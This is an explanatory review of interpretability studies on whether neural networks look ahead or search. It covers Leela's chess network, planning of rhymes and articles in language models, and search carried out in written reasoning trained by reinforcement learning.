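Jenner and colleagues started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles in which only one move wins. They counted the opponent's replies as moves, so the third move of a puzzle is the player's second. They kept puzzles at least three moves long where a tiny Leela network assigned low probability to the player's correct moves and the full network assigned each of them at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, so that there was one particular third move to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

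This filter favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece there. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers altered the board slightly, for instance by removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that hardly affected the tiny network, to keep obvious clues the same. They then copied one square's activations from the altered board into the run on the real board. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square,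 the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50% to 37%.

Information on h4 has to reach g6 or the knight's starting square to affect the knight's move, because the output stage scores the move from those two squares. The network, a transformer, moves information between squares through 360 attention heads. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues set the single number controlling that connection to zero, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had much less effect. But in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, removing the other 4,095 did more damage, so the head's role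 seems tied to sacrifices.

Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. The researchers found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles longer than three moves, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square. The log-odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use information about what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

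The last piece of evidence was a probe that predicted the third move from the network's activations. Using the activations after layer 12, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. The probe was also given the first move's landing square, and the researchers tested it only on puzzles that the network solves and whose replies are nearly forced. Its accuracy would presumably be lower in ordinary positions.

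In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that the probe alone would be only suggestive and that the interventions were stronger evidence. Their effects were often large, but some puzzles showed no effect. Jenner guessed that look-ahead is always running to some extent, and that rules of thumb often determine the move without it. Bush and colleagues changed a network's moves in Sokoban by adding a probe's direction, but Jenner had no comparable result in chess.

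### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the landing square of the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better than one on a random network. Seven moves therefore seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

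The mechanism depends heavily on the kind of position. L12H12 responds most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved and the player then moves somewhere else. It responds to this pattern at moves three to five as well as one to three, which suggests a general procedure rather than a separate memory for each combination. It also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more in other lines. Cruz cautions that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A trained response to "sacrifice here, checkmate there" would also depend on the square where the checkmate happens.

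Cruz then looked for positions with two promising lines. A position qualified only if the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and predicted with high confidence how both lines would continue. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. L12H12 also seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

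This result fits what one would expect if the network looked ahead along both lines. The more informative finding is that damage to a move's later continuation makes the move itself less likely. The rise in the other move's probability is less informative because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so lowering one of two leading moves will raise the other even if the network never compares them internally.

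### Winning moves that disappear

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) examines puzzles that the network seemed to solve partway through and then got wrong.

They used a technique called the logit lens. To read the network's preferences at a given layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed what remained through the usual output stage. The resulting players got stronger with depth. In a tournament, the policy from layer 5 rated 993, layer 10 rated 1082, layer 13 rated 1670 and the full network 2268. (The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the last but one.)

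The ranking of moves often changed completely across the layers. In one puzzle that the network solved, the early layers favoured captures. By layer 9 the leading move was a queen check that loses the queen, and at layer 12 it was a quiet rook move. The correct move, a knight sacrifice, led at layer 13 with 49% and finished with 88%.

Sandmann and colleagues use the term "forgotten puzzles" for those in which the correct move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. To exclude puzzles whose continuation was too hard for the network, they also required it to find the rest of the winning line after the first move was played.

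Sacrifices feature in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the filters already favour sacrifices. In an unfiltered set of 10,000 puzzles, which allows a fairer comparison, 57% of forgotten puzzles and 26% of solved ones involved a sacrifice. In the filtered set, the correct moves were mostly checks or captures, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two. Leela may have missed some of the mates in Miłosz and colleagues' tests because of failures of this kind, rather than because it could not look far enough ahead.

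The change happens mostly at the very end of the network. Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each square on its own. The correct move led in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles after layer 13, in 63.4% after the last layer's attention step, and in none after its feed-forward step.

#### What the value head registers

The network has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Sandmann and colleagues used it to evaluate the positions after the correct move and after the network's preferred move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move.

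At the puzzle position, the value head estimated the chance of winning at only 21.6% on average, compared with 75.6% after the correct move. The second figure comes from a separate run of the network, with the correct move already made. Both the network's choice of move and its value estimate therefore miss the win at the puzzle position.

### Whether look-ahead had found the answer

The logit lens reads a move from each layer, which gives a network many chances to produce the right one. Its middle layers play at a rating of around 1000 and some of them favour checks and captures, so they might pick a winning sacrifice without calculating why it wins. If that explained all the forgotten puzzles, the last layer would only be discarding correct moves that earlier layers had picked by luck.

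Sandmann and colleagues tested this by repeating the look-ahead experiments on forgotten puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's landing square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. By this standard it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

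They also tested whether the network's preference for the correct move depended on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move led at layer 13, and cut the connection in head L12H12 from the third move's landing square to the first's. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 connections instead. Also cutting the matching connection in a second head raised the share from 29.9% to 44.4%.

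These are lower bounds, because the information can travel by other routes. They make it hard to dismiss all forgotten puzzles as lucky guesses, but they don't show that look-ahead was necessary in most of those puzzles. The paper's statement that the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it" is too strong to describe every case.

### A preference for safe play

To find out what replaces the winning moves, Sandmann and colleagues used hand-written formulas from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, that score features such as the safety of each king. For a feature c, they measured each layer's preference as

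Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) [c(s_m) − c(s)]

Here s is the current position, s_m is the position after move m, and π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to m. If a layer gave 70% to a move that improved king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that worsened it by 20, the layer's preference would be +1.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the late layers put more weight on protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on making threats. The researchers then found the direction in activation space that most increased the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13. They chose the size of the push using the unfiltered puzzles. After they removed the few puzzles that appeared in both sets, the push recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

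On the 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, the same push raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had missed before, but missed 129 it had solved. Pushes in random directions helped much less. This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. However, the push was half as large as an average activation, and with it the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so some of the improvement must come from making the network more aggressive in general. That helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices.

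A push at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the unfiltered set. In these puzzles, the correct move's probability changed through the middle layers much as it had without the push, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds came in the last layer. The early push therefore seems to have weakened the final change rather than helped the network find the move.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of a similar mistake by a newer Leela network. White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues decomposed the network's computation into simpler features and altered them one at a time. They traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to defending a pawn. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles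 in several other Leela networks, but ran their steering experiments on only one network.

#### Why training leaves the mistake in place

The network's training targets are the visit counts of a tree search. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, and the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of them. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution rather than towards safe play, but they probably never came up. The last layer's adjustments usually improve play, adding about 600 rating points, and training strengthened them across ordinary games where caution helps.

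An external search can correct the mistake, though it needs more work to overcome the last layer's preference. The table gives the share of puzzles in which the engine played the correct first move, using move probabilities from either the last layer or layer 13:

| Search limit, in positions | Forgotten, last layer | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, last layer | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
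| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

One pass through the network can thus contain both look-ahead and a trained preference for a certain kind of move, and the preference can override the look-ahead. The same training loop produced both. Because the network plays quiet moves instead of these sacrifices, someone who saw only its moves might wrongly conclude that it had no look-ahead. Finding the look-ahead mechanism and assuming that it chose the moves would lead to the wrong prediction that the network plays the sacrifices.

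### Whether the network searches

Look-ahead along one good line does not meet the three-part test for search, because the test requires at least two candidates. Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network compares lines. In the interview, Jenner described two procedures that would fit their results. The network might detect a possible checkmate and work back to a move that prepares it, or it might evaluate what could follow each of several first moves. Only the second procedure would clearly be search.

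Cruz's two-line puzzles suggest that the network represents more than one candidate move. Lin and colleagues also found that different candidates depend on largely separate sets of features. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the output stage scores each move from its own pair of squares, which encourages separate computations even without look-ahead.

There is less evidence that the network evaluates the positions at the end of the lines. The piece-movement experiment shows that it uses some consequences of later moves, but nobody has found an internal score for the end of a line. Jenner mentioned an unpublished check on a few positions with two ways to start a checkmate. Disrupting one of them left the value head's estimate high, but disrupting both lowered it, as would happen if the network had computed that either was enough to win.

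The forgotten puzzles count against the idea that the final choice follows such evaluations closely. In 97.0% of them, the network's own value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network plays. The value head's estimate for the puzzle position, a 21.6% chance of winning, is also close to the average over the moves the policy might play, which Sandmann and colleagues calculated as 23.0%. An estimate based on the best available move would be at least 75.6%. The value head learns to predict the results of games, including those in which the player misses the best move, so the match with the average doesn't rule out a comparison of moves elsewhere in the network.

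Current evidence indicates that Leela's network looks ahead, probably along more than one line of play, and that what it finds affects its choice of move. Researchers don't yet know whether it chooses by comparing the outcomes of those lines. The case for search is weaker than it is for the Sokoban agent, where researchers have traced how competing routes form and suppress one another.

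## Planning within language models before words are written

Like the chess network, a language model makes each choice in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. It can also read the activations it produced at earlier positions, so it could settle on a later word early and use it while writing the words in between. Its basic training doesn't obviously encourage this, because the model only learns to predict the next word of existing text. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues argue in *Thinking into the Future* (2026) that this objective forces a model to commit to one continuation at every step instead of exploring several.

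### Why the next word can depend on a later one

Predicting the next word well sometimes requires information about the word after it. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "a" or "an", depending on the noun that follows. Suppose the noun is "accountant" with a probability of 70%, "bookkeeper" with 20% and "cashier" with 10%. The best prediction for "an" is then 70%, because

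P(an) = the sum of P(noun) over all nouns that take "an"

A model that estimates the noun first will better predict whether the article is "a" or "an". But a network could also learn a direct link from financial records to "an" without representing "accountant". It would then produce the same sentence through a trained response, with no plan.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of a later word at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a similar division and require causal evidence for both parts. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and suppressing that representation may stop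 it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning, but probably not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

Rhyming couplets give a model more opportunity to plan. Suppose a model must continue a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It could improvise, writing a sensible second line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could plan, picking a word such as "rabbit" at the line break and writing a line that ends with it.

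### Rabbit and habit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test of whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans words before writing them. The researchers had set out to show that it didn't. They used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that re-expressed the model's computation as 30 million features, most of which respond to one recognisable concept each.

Without any intervention, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced "rabbit" back through the features that had contributed to it. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for both words were active at the line break, before the model began writing the second line.

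When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed to suit the new ending, which is evidence of backward planning as well as forward planning. When they injected a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

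In the carrot poem, researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected the one for "green" at each position in turn. Only the edit at the line break changed the ending. If the features had just pushed the model towards saying a word, the edit would probably have worked best right before the last word.

This is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans, but weaker evidence of how often, since the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed a plan, or the model may have written without one. The test of different positions used only one poem, and outsiders can't repeat any of this exactly because the model and the transcoder are private.

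### The same couplet in smaller models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that pointed to "habit" early in the line. Suppressing these features also had to change the next word, change at least one word in between and remove "habit" from the ending. No features met these conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised.

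The same model met these criteria in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which required the index "1" later in the line. Features for "1" were active while the model was choosing an earlier comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appeared. The change from comma to bracket is useful evidence that information about the sorting rule affected earlier choices, but the disappearance of "1" adds little because there was nowhere to put it once the bracket had closed.

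Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for Haiku's mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering at the line break had a large effect, but only on the next word. In one set of 720 lines from a Gemma model, 703 began with the injected word, but steering didn't change the rhyme at the end. Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, which might miss features that store a plan, so he also replaced all of Gemma's activations at the line break with those from a poem that was identical except for the word to be rhymed. The rhyme matched the other poem in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin concludes that these models don't show the Haiku result, but this doesn't refute the result in a much larger model.

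### Steering towards a different rhyme

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and for each family generated 85 first lines to build the steering vectors and 20 to test them. To steer from one family to another, they added 1.5 times the difference between the two families' average activations at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. They sampled 1,000 couplets for each of 20 pairs of families.

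Steering at the last word worked in every model, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. After a line ending in "wing", for example, Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the second line. If the model had chosen the earlier words to lead up to a rhyme, it should often supply that rhyme again without seeing the first line. All the models did this more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one.

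The meaning of the rhyming words could explain part of this result. Many "-ight" words relate to light or darkness, so a steering vector made from lines that end in them might push the model towards that subject. A line about something golden could then end in "light" even if the model had not planned a rhyme.

The question-answering experiments avoid some of this problem. Maar and colleagues used 20 pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale". In all 23 models, steering near the end of the question changed both how often the model gave each noun and the article before it.

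They also gave Gemma3 27B questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" On this question, steering made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers put "is" into the prompt instead, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed something about the number as well as the verb. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, however, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time.

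### Scale and backward planning in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen studied one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen-3, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their main test used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". The two smallest models always predicted "a". The 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two models in between improved steadily with size.

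In a similar test, models had to choose between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The 8-billion-parameter model already chose correctly every time. The small models could do the subtraction but failed to use the number when choosing the verb that comes before it, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In the models that succeeded, transcoders showed that features for "accountant" activated others that promoted "an". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features during the edits. The "accountant" features therefore promote "an" largely through other features rather than directly.

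Couplets gave a different result, which Hanna and Ameisen count as forward planning. The largest Qwen-3 model in this part of the study rhymed about 60% of the time. When they suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and injected those for another sound, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

Researchers tested backward planning by removing the last word from lines the model had written with and without steering towards a new rhyme. They then steered the model towards that rhyme and let it finish both kinds of line. If the steered lines had prepared the way for the new rhyme, the model should have found the rhyme more easily when finishing them. It did about equally well with both, even though steering had changed the words in the middle of the lines.

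The traced circuit explains how a model can rhyme in this way. Near the end of the second line, some features detect that the line is almost over. These features direct attention to the end of the first line, and the model copies the rhyme sound from there. It can write most of the second line before using that sound.

Hanna and Ameisen found some signs of planning over shorter distances. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the phrase "in the night". When they injected such features into ordinary stories, the model sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led to the word, but only about 10% of the outputs were coherent and contained both the word and earlier words adapted to it.

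Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training provides little pressure to plan backwards. If a model in training fails to predict "an", it still sees "an" in the training text and can go on to predict "accountant", so it gets only one word wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which might encourage it to prepare for later words, but they didn't test this.

### Where the rhyme is stored

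Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probes with activation patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word the model would write, and tested them on another 200. The probes did much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, especially in large models. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. But in ordinary text, probes trained to predict a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

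For the patching experiment, they used five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from one prompt into the other and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the other prompt's word. The table gives the results when they copied every layer at a single position:

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
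|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, patching single layers showed the information moving from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word worked until about layer 30, when its effect fell sharply and patching the line break began to work, reaching 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads accounted for most of the transfer. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the rhyme changed in 57% of samples. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be sampling error.

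### Why the studies seem to disagree

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, whereas Ma and Rui found a causally active plan at the line break in only one model. The two groups' results agree more than their conclusions do. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B. When Ma and Rui tried steering on the largest model of each family, they saw the same pattern as with patching.

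Changing the information stored at the last word of the first line from "fright" to "fear" does little to show whether the model plans. A model that improvises also has to look back at that word to find out what to rhyme with. The change is much like changing the word in the prompt, so the ending should change either way.

| Method | What a positive result shows | Could an improvising model give it? |
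|---|---|---|
| Probe at the line break | The rhyme is readable there | Yes, if the model never uses the copy stored there |
| Steering or patching at the last word | The model uses that word's sound to rhyme | Yes, by looking back at the word when it needs a rhyme |
| Steering at the line break | Adding a push there can change the rhyme | Possibly, if the push is unlike anything the model normally produces |
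| Patching natural activations at the line break | Information the model itself stored there can determine the rhyme | Yes, if it uses the stored sound only at the end of the line |
| Finishing the line without the first line | The words in between make the rhyme likelier | Yes, if they merely share a subject with the rhyme word |

A plan that can be decoded from a model's activations can have very little effect on what the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. For Llama-3 8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, this produced the other animal less than 10% of the time. *ParaScopes* (2025) reports that decoders could recover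 the equivalent of 5 to 10 tokens of upcoming text from Llama 3.2 3B, with a sharp change at paragraph breaks. That result alone doesn't show that the decoded information affects what the model writes.

A failed patch is also ambiguous. When Ma and Rui patched the line break, the original word was still in the first line, so the model could get the old rhyme from there. A result near zero shows that the line break didn't override the word, but the line break may still have had some influence. Maar and colleagues found this kind of duplicated rhyme information in Gemma3 27B. Blocking attention to either the last word or the line break did little harm to its rhyming, but blocking both did a great deal.

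The disagreement over backward planning is harder to settle. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before asking a model to finish the second, so any help in finding the rhyme had to come from the earlier words of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering towards the new rhyme. The model could get the rhyme directly from the steering, which might have hidden a small contribution from the words before it. But they are less likely to have mistaken a shared subject for a plan, because they steered with features for sounds.

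Maar and colleagues found planned articles in small models and Hanna and Ameisen mostly didn't, probably because their questions differed in difficulty. Maar and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three small models had answered correctly. They also chose the best layer and position for steering in each model, and counted any predictable shift in the articles as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model chose the right article without steering.

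The evidence for a plan about a particular word also comes mainly from Haiku. Most of the couplet experiments on open models changed a rhyme sound, which leaves many possible endings. When Maar and colleagues steered models to choose "night" over "light" or the reverse, the probability shifted by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Planning for specific words may become more common in stronger models, and all the models in these studies are weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

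### Several candidate words and search

Claude 3.5 Haiku passes the first part of the three-part test for search because it represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the same time. Nobody has shown that it passes the second part, which requires computing how good the result of each would be. "Rabbit" fits the rhyme and is associated with carrots, so these two cues could activate it strongly without the model computing what line it would lead to.

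Suppressing "rabbit" doesn't test the third part, because it removes a candidate rather than worsening its evaluation. The model might switch to "habit" because that was the next most active word. Another test could leave both words active but forbid the phrases that usually lead up to "rabbit", such as comparisons with "like a". A model that evaluated possible lines should favour "habit" at the line break, while one that relied on rhyme and subject would still favour "rabbit" and have difficulty later in the line, like the colour policy at the wall.

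Language models predict probabilities, so it isn't unusual for them to hold several candidate words at once. To choose the right article for someone who handles financial records, a model may need to give some weight to "accountant", "bookkeeper" and "cashier" together. It can add up their probabilities without evaluating which would make the best sentence. Choosing the words that lead up to the planned word needn't involve comparison either. In the Qwen-3 circuit, "accountant" activates "an" through learned connections, so the circuit is a fairly clear case of a plan without search.

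*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) similarly distinguishes between representing a possible future, computing something about it and using it to guide a choice, each of which needs its own evidence. Even showing that a model represents an unchosen option is hard. When there are only two options, a probe that can predict the model's choice can also identify the other option by elimination. To avoid this, Sion built pairs of symbolic environments in which the choice and the available options stayed the same but a different unchosen option had a continuation, and checked that the activations for the options themselves were identical in both members of a pair. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

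That result doesn't rule out that language models sometimes represent options they don't choose. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that small models trained to find paths carried information about many upcoming tokens before they wrote the first, while models trained on strings from an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few. As Sion notes, the study also found information about correct continuations that the models didn't use. Representing unused continuations is closer to what search requires than planning a single rhyme, but a model could hold information about two valid paths simply because it has encoded the graph. Similarly, the rhyme experiments show that some models prepare for a later word, but not that any of them chose the word by comparing the lines it could lead to.

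## Search carried out in written reasoning

There is little evidence that language models compare options within a single pass through the network, but a model that writes before it answers can compare them in writing. Because its earlier text becomes part of its input, it can write down a candidate, write an evaluation of it and use that evaluation in what it writes next. The text carries partial results forward, as recurrent activations do in the Sokoban agent.

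### One puzzle, line by line

In the game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, give the example of making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. An invented attempt that uses each number once might run as follows:

| Written line | Step |
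|---|---|
| 30 + 25 = 55, and 55 − 4 × 3 = 43. | Proposes a first candidate and works out its result |
| 43 is 11 too high. | Checks the result against the target |
| Adding 30 and 25 makes too much, so drop that. | Abandons the candidate |
| 32 is 8 × 4, so keep the 4 and make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. | Works backwards from the target and sets a subgoal |
| 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 × 3 = 15. | Proposes a second candidate |
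| 15 isn't 8. | Checks it against the subgoal |
| Go back to 5 and add the 3 instead: 5 + 3 = 8. | Backs up one step and retries |
| 8 × 4 = 32, with every number used once. | Checks the whole solution and stops |

Four numbers form 7,680 expressions if one counts every order, choice of operations and placement of brackets separately. The fourth line reserves the 4 for a final multiplication, which narrows the search to the 192 ways of combining the other three numbers.

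The attempt appears to pass the three-part test for search. It contains several candidates, works out what each one comes to, and keeps or drops each according to the result. To confirm the third part, someone could replace a correct check with a false one, such as "8 × 4 = 34, too high", and let the model continue. If it went on to try another combination, its choice would depend on the written evaluation. (A capable model might also notice the false sum and correct it.)

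A network could produce all of this from trained responses if it had learned to write "too high" after a number above the target, and to try something else after "too high". No single step would have to be a search.

Changing the target in the prompt to 60 would redirect the search, because (30 − 25) × 3 × 4 would then be a solution. This easy form of retargeting shows only that the model takes an objective from its instructions, not that the network contains an objective of its own that engineers could find and replace.

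### How rewarding answers trains a habit of searching

Reinforcement learning can produce this kind of text without anyone scoring the steps. In *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a base model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet gone through training on worked solutions. They used a template to instruct the model to reason before answering, and rewarded it for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

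For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward r_i with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0, leaving aside the reward for format. Each correct answer then gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. As in the junction example, these values scale the changes to the policy. Each value applies to the whole written answer, so if a correct answer contains a wrong turn, the word "wait" and a fresh start, the update makes all three more likely.

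The training loop teaches a model to propose, check and retry in response to text. A model that combines these trained responses in sequence at run time is searching, so search and trained response describe the same system at different scales.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The number of reflective words in its answers, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", grew five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became much more common after step 8,000.

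These word counts are only a rough sign of search. The list also included "but" and "however", and longer answers tend to contain more of every word. Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which led to a jump in both length and accuracy. This may explain part of the late rise in "wait".

### What the base model has to bring

An update can only strengthen what the model already sometimes writes. Gandhi and colleagues tested an implication of this by training two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown in the same way. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

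The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' writing: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. All four appear in the attempt above. Qwen showed them much more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and as Qwen improved, it verified and backtracked more often.

Llama did as well as Qwen when it was fine-tuned on written examples of these behaviours before the reinforcement learning was repeated. Examples that reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at about 30–35%, so training it to write more wasn't enough. This is good evidence that the habit of checking and retrying mattered more than knowing solutions, at least for small models in one game.

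Reinforcement learning also chose among the habits. When the examples contained all four, training strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

Late in training, Qwen stopped writing verdicts such as "too high" and just listed attempts until it reached one that worked. Since it still stopped at the right answer, the evaluation had presumably moved from the text into the network's activations. The system would then still be searching, although its text would show only the attempts and not their evaluation.

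### New abilities or more frequent ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities or makes it use old ones more often. Much of the argument relies on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises the main evidence for the second view, a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues. Reinforcement learning often raised a model's score when it had one attempt at each problem, but the base model matched and sometimes beat the trained model when both had many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one success rate to 40% and lowers the other to zero. The average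 score for one attempt rises from 5% to 20%, while the score for 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

The update rule helps explain why training might not teach a model to solve harder problems. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. According to the 2026 paper, a suitable curriculum, or planned progression of training problems, can enable a model to solve problems that its base model could not.

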